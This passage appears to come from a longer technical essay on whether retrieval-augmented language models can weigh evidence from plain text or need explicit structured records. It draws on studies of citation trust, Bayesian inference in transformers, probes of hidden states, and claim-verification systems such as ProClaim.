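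However, GRADE can give high certainty to a result from a single study. The same cholera review does so for a risk ratio of 0.20 after five years, from one trial with 54,519 participants. When a small trial finds a large effect, Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider lowering its rating even if the confidence interval excludes no effect, because there may be too few patients to trust an effect that large. That is a sensible default, but reviewers who have a good reason to believe the small trial have to argue for it in the text of the review.

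## Whether the case against flat context holds

Developers of structured systems object to leaving the weighing of evidence to a model that reads plain text. *ArbGraph* (2026), for example, builds a graph of claims with separate links for support and contradiction, so that later steps do not have to infer them from the text. Set out in steps, the case against flat context is:

1. An evidence-based answer should convey how reliable its sources are, how much doubt remains and how far the sources support it independently.
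2. Flat context does not carry this information.
3. Implicit aggregation does not compute it.
4. Explicit structure does.

Therefore, evidence-based answers need structured evidence.

Each premise is partly true. The conclusion also goes further than the premises support, because a system could let a model read the passages and also keep an explicit record.

### What readers take from citations

An answer should convey the quality of its evidence, but this only helps if readers use the information well. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested how people respond to citations, the most common sign of evidence. In the study, 303 people each put ten questions to a chatbot running on GPT-4 and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw cited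 pages that a search engine had found for the text of the answer, and others saw pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. In a regression that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points over no citations. Random citations raised it by 0.126 points, 0.268 less than relevant ones.

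Ding and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that even random citations increase trust. The gain of 0.126 is not much larger than the standard errors of about 0.09 on the two estimates behind it. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent observations, which probably makes the standard errors too small. The evidence that citations in general raise trust is stronger.

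Participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its address, in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 did so at least once. When they checked a random citation this way, average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Even the relevant pages came from a search made after GPT-4 had written the answer, and the experiment did not test whether they supported it.

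The study supports the first premise in one respect. Five links earned hardly more trust than one, so readers do not seem to get much sense of independent support from a row of links. The study also suggests a risk for structured systems, because a table of weights or a figure of 79% also looks rigorous and might raise trust whether or not the numbers are right.

### Source details are also text

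*EvidentialRAG* lists three variables that it claims plain concatenation hides: which answer each passage supports, how much evidence it provides and whether the passages conflict. "Hides" is too strong, because the claims in the log entry and the news items remain in the text when concatenated, and a reader can tell that they disagree. Two more sentences could state how reliable each source is and that the news items share an origin. In tests by Shao and colleagues, the best models gave almost exact answers when the prompt included such details.

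Structured evidence also tends to reach the generator as text. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), an agent keeps a ledger of evidence while it works with several types of media, and its planning model reads the ledger as a block of text of limited length. At that point, flat and structured evidence differ only in layout and content.

The premise describes what systems usually put in the context better than it describes what the context can hold. A retriever that cuts pages into 100-word passages can separate a claim from the date, byline or agency credit elsewhere on the page.

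Some of the missing information isn't on any page. The 90% has to come from comparing the log with what happened on many days, and if nobody has done that, a claim table will have an empty column where flat context has nothing. Information about whether studies are independent can be missing in the same way. *GraphEcho* (2026) tests whether a model treats several routes to the same document in a graph as extra support. It gives each document an identifier but warns that this does not make two studies statistically independent. An identifier stops a system from counting one paper twice, but it does not show whether two papers analysed the same patients.

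### Training a transformer to predict as Bayes' theorem requires

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can learn to combine evidence correctly without being given a rule for doing so. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced a transformer trained this way, called a prior-data fitted network. Its developers choose a prior, in the form of a program that generates artificial datasets, and train the network to predict a hidden item in each dataset from the others.

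For the bridge, such a program might simulate 1,000 days, with the bridge closed on 500 of them. The log is right 90% of the time and the press report 70%, and three newsrooms copy the report. On about 170 days, the log records a closure and the three news items report an open bridge. The bridge was closed on about 135 of these days (500 × 0.9 × 0.3) and open on about 35 (500 × 0.1 × 0.7).

Training penalises the network by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the true answer. Over these 170 days, the average penalty is lowest when the network gives a closure a probability of 135/170 = 0.79, which is the Bayesian answer. The network doesn't need a programmed rule about copies, because the simulated days already contain copying.

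In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove that the Bayesian prediction has the lowest possible average penalty, then test whether transformers with about 2.7 million parameters, tiny by current standards, achieve it. In one task, a secret code paired each of 20 symbols with a different output. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes, far too many to memorise. Once the model has seen 15 pairs, five outputs remain possible for a new symbol, so the correct uncertainty is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The transformer's uncertainty was off by 0.003 bits on average, compared with 1.85 bits for a plain network of the same size without attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer look up earlier parts of its input.

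In another task, the network had to track a hidden state that changed over time. Its error was 0.000075 bits on sequences as long as those in training and 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times as long. But a second transformer of nearly the same size had an error of 0.049 bits on this task, so precision depends heavily on how the network is set up and trained. Agarwal and colleagues limit their claim to problems where the evidence can be processed one item at a time.

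Later work extends the result to predictions of continuous quantities. Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, construct weights that let a transformer perform Gaussian process regression, a standard statistical method. Each attention layer performs one step of an iterative calculation of the prediction and its uncertainty, and the error shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. The network becomes less accurate when given many more data points than in training, although extra layers help. In an example with house prices, a trained network matched the exact method except in areas with no nearby sales. Errors there are serious because an accurate estimate of uncertainty matters most where evidence is missing. *Universal priors* (2026) also reports a trained transformer that came very close to the exact Bayesian estimator.

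These networks learned from simulated cases with known answers, while a language model first learns from text. By the same theorem, its ideal prediction is the continuation that people are most likely to write. If people who read three matching news items usually conclude that the bridge was open, a model that predicts their writing perfectly will write that too. Further training can change this, but only if it rewards the model for handling copies and unreliable sources correctly.

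### What current language models do with evidence

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested general-purpose language models on the game Twenty Questions and on an invented world of proteins. Each protein test had new classes, new measurements and random probabilities, so the models could not rely on memory. A program calculated the correct posterior. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models matched the correct posterior when a formula for it existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also came close on problems without an exact formula.

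This refutes the strong version of the third premise, that language models cannot combine evidence correctly in context. But a model that writes a program to apply Bayes' rule is using an explicit fusion rule that a person can read, rather than implicit aggregation. The experimenters also fixed the prior and the rules linking evidence to classes, and retrieved passages rarely include either.

A correct probability may also rest on the wrong amount of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with coin tosses. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both make heads 50% likely on the next toss. But if twelve of the next sixteen tosses are heads, the probability should rise to 14/20 = 0.70 in the first case and only 33/58 = 0.57 in the second.

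Li and colleagues gave nine open models evidence about a coin, then added new tosses to measure how much weight the models gave the old evidence. A perfect reasoner would count 64 old tosses as 64. When the prompt listed the tosses one by one, they counted as 20 to 53, depending on the model, and when it gave only the totals, they counted as 9 to 151. The models ranged from 8 to 397 billion parameters, and the largest were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first reasoned and wrote the totals into the context, the same evidence counted as 58 to 67 in either form. The final answer followed the written total even when that total was wrong.

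The same weakness could affect any system that searches in several rounds, although coin tosses are very different from retrieved documents. A model might make a sensible estimate of 79% after the first search, then give far too much or too little weight to the next passage.

Other tests found similar gaps. In *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026), larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities from evidence, but this did not reliably improve predictions that depended on those quantities. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes simulated court cases in which models were roughly Bayesian by default, but their probability of conviction dropped sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. The order of the evidence still had some effect when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

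The third premise is therefore false as a claim about what transformers can compute, though it often holds for the answers current models give without working through the evidence. For models that reason at length, much depends on whether the passages state the information needed for the calculation.

### What explicit structure leaves to a model

A fusion rule combines numbers, but a neural network usually determines what they refer to. *InfoGatherer* uses a language model to propose the variables in its network of beliefs. In *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a language model extracts each fact along with the words that support it, and the system discards any fact it cannot match to a quotation. This catches invented facts, but a model can still copy the right sentence and draw the wrong claim from it.

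Structured methods also need someone to choose their thresholds. *EvoTrustRAG* scores on a five-level scale how clearly one conflicting fact replaced another, and treats the two as unordered if the score is too low. *ArbGraph* links claims only if they are similar enough, and acknowledges that a low threshold creates false links while a high one misses real conflicts. With *EvidentialRAG*'s default settings, an uncertainty of 0.34 leads to a direct answer and 0.36 to an explanation of the disagreement, although the evidence is almost the same.

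The most serious loss may be the qualifications in the text. Suppose the full log entry states that the bridge was closed to lorries from 6:00 to 14:00, and the press report describes the afternoon. A claim table without a column for time records a "yes" from the log and a "no" from the press report, and the fusion rule returns 79%. But both sources may be right, and a haulier who crossed at 15:00 needs to know the hours. A generator that reads the passages could notice that the two reports are compatible. A time column would solve this case, but the next entry might apply only to one direction of travel or to lorries above a certain weight.

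The formula itself can also be flawed. In *EvidentialRAG*, for example, the order of the passages changes the result. Explicit structure can hold all three quantities, but it doesn't guarantee that their values are correct.

### Three senses of "represent"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "represent", which can mean three things. Information can be encoded in the network, meaning an outside tool could read it from the hidden states. It can be used in the answer, meaning that changing it changes the answer. It can also be open to inspection, meaning a person can read and correct it.

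*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can have information in one sense and lack it in another. Six models estimated a figure, such as a customer retention rate, from a message thread in which four sources disagreed. One source sometimes backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval from 74.97% to 75.03% based on a sample of 2,400. The correct interval would be about 3.5 points wide, nearly sixty times the width given.

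When the models reviewed this claim alone, all six identified the flaw at least 95% of the time. They had more trouble with the impossible statistics in the marketing scenario. When the source was outnumbered in the thread, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The models sometimes questioned the numbers while reasoning but then usually relied on the source anyway.

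Pradhan and Goley also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on two of the models. When a claim stood alone, the probes could tell valid statistics from impossible ones, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the thread of four sources, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56, so the probes could no longer detect the difference. A different probe, for whether a source's method sounded appropriate, kept working in the thread. Pradhan and Goley also disrupted and restored parts of one model's internal state, which confirmed that its estimate depended on the wording about the method.

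They also tried a prompt that listed the exact checks to make, and describe the result as blanket scepticism because it lowered trust in valid statistics too. By their own figures, however, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 became more selective. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the lone source, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the lone source fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, it fell by 0.22 and 0.04. A real system, though, would not know in advance which checks to list.

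Researchers disagree about how much information language models encode but don't express. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports a probe that detects whether the source text supports part of a summary. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the probe scored 0.98 out of 1 on news summaries but only 0.70 on a harder set of contradictions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on findings that probes often give confidence estimates that are better calibrated than those the models state. By contrast, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not" in its full title.

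Even a model that weighs evidence perfectly inside its network would not meet the demand for inspection. In *Position*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that RAG lets people verify what sources say but not how a model reasons about them. They propose records of a model's reasoning that people can approve or reject, listing claims, supporting evidence and limits of scope. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) describes a similar record for writers, with the claim, the evidence, the relation between them and a rationale. *When Retrieval Makes an Answer Sound Safer Than It Is*, in the newsletter tairc, recommends also keeping any rewritten query and the exact passages the generator received.

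An answer might not be based on the record even when the record is open, because a model can write a plausible rationale that had no effect on its conclusion. This cannot happen if a program computes the conclusion from the record. The table applies the three senses to both sides of the argument.

| Sense of "represent" | Does the case against flat context hold? | Does explicit structure do better? |
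|---|---|---|
| Encoded in the network | Mostly not as a limit on transformers. Evidence about current models is mixed | Not necessarily, since a network still reads the passages |
| Used in the answer | Often, but it depends on the model, its reasoning and the details in the text | Yes, if a formula draws the conclusion. If the generator does, it may ignore the record |
| Open to inspection | Yes, unless the model writes out its weighing and the answer follows from it | Yes, and this includes its mistakes |

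The argument is therefore strongest for a haulier contesting a fine, who has to show how the sources lead to the conclusion. A haulier who only wants the most likely answer has less reason to care whether the weights are visible.

### Keeping both the passages and a record

Some newer systems have a model keep an explicit record as it reads the sources. The ledger in *Omni-Decision* has separate fields for open questions, facts found, confirmed evidence and contradictions to resolve, which distinguishes missing evidence from conflicting evidence. However, the planning model receives each new observation only once, so any qualification left out of the ledger is lost unless the agent looks it up again.

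*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) adds a check before a claim enters the record. Each claim comes with the location of its source. A program compares exact values, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored figure. Claims that need interpretation go to a separate model call that reads only the claim and the cited passage. The system rejects a claim if it cannot retrieve the source, and it records both accepted and rejected claims. The check tests whether a passage supports a claim, but not whether the passage is true.

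The most informative test is in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They built 718 claims from expert databases on molecular biology, exoplanets and atomic nuclei, such as that one protein activates another. Their system, ProClaim, searches for papers and stores short facts in a file outside the model's context, each with a link to its paper and a label for whether it supports or refutes the claim. A small trained network determines when the evidence is sufficient.

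Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same retrieved papers in different forms to isolate the effect of the record. The table shows averages over 200 claims, 40 from each of five sets.

| What the model read | Agreed with the experts (%) | Declined to decide (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 36 | 59 |
| Abstracts | 65 | 23 |
| Full text where available | 70 | 15 |
| Labelled facts | 77 | 9 |
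| Labelled facts and abstracts | 76 | 9 |

The labelled facts gave better results than the papers they came from, although a model with only nine billion parameters had extracted them. Adding the abstracts back did not help in this test. That may be because every claim was a single sentence to support or refute, so qualifications mattered little.

The record produced this gain by making the model more willing to commit to an answer. When it did commit, it was right about 85% of the time whether it had the abstracts or the facts. Answering more often is useful if the model was too cautious, but it does not show that the record improved the model's judgement of the evidence.

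The full ProClaim system agreed with the experts on 77% of these claims, compared with 63% for an agent that saw the same kind of extracted facts but kept them in its context. That agent declined to answer more often (31% versus 11%) and was wrong less often (about 5% versus 12%). If a correct answer scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the agent scores higher than ProClaim once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 2. The two systems also searched and stopped differently, so the comparison does not isolate the value of storing facts separately.

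Across all 718 claims, ProClaim agreed with the experts 73% of the time, compared with 68% for the general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex. Codex did better than ProClaim on protein signalling (86% to 80%), as did Claude Code on gene regulation (82% to 72%). ProClaim's largest lead was on atomic nuclei, where the other agents declined most of the claims.

None of these records, as described, includes a reliability rating for each source or marks reports that share an origin. In the bridge example, the generator would still have to use the passages to detect the copying.
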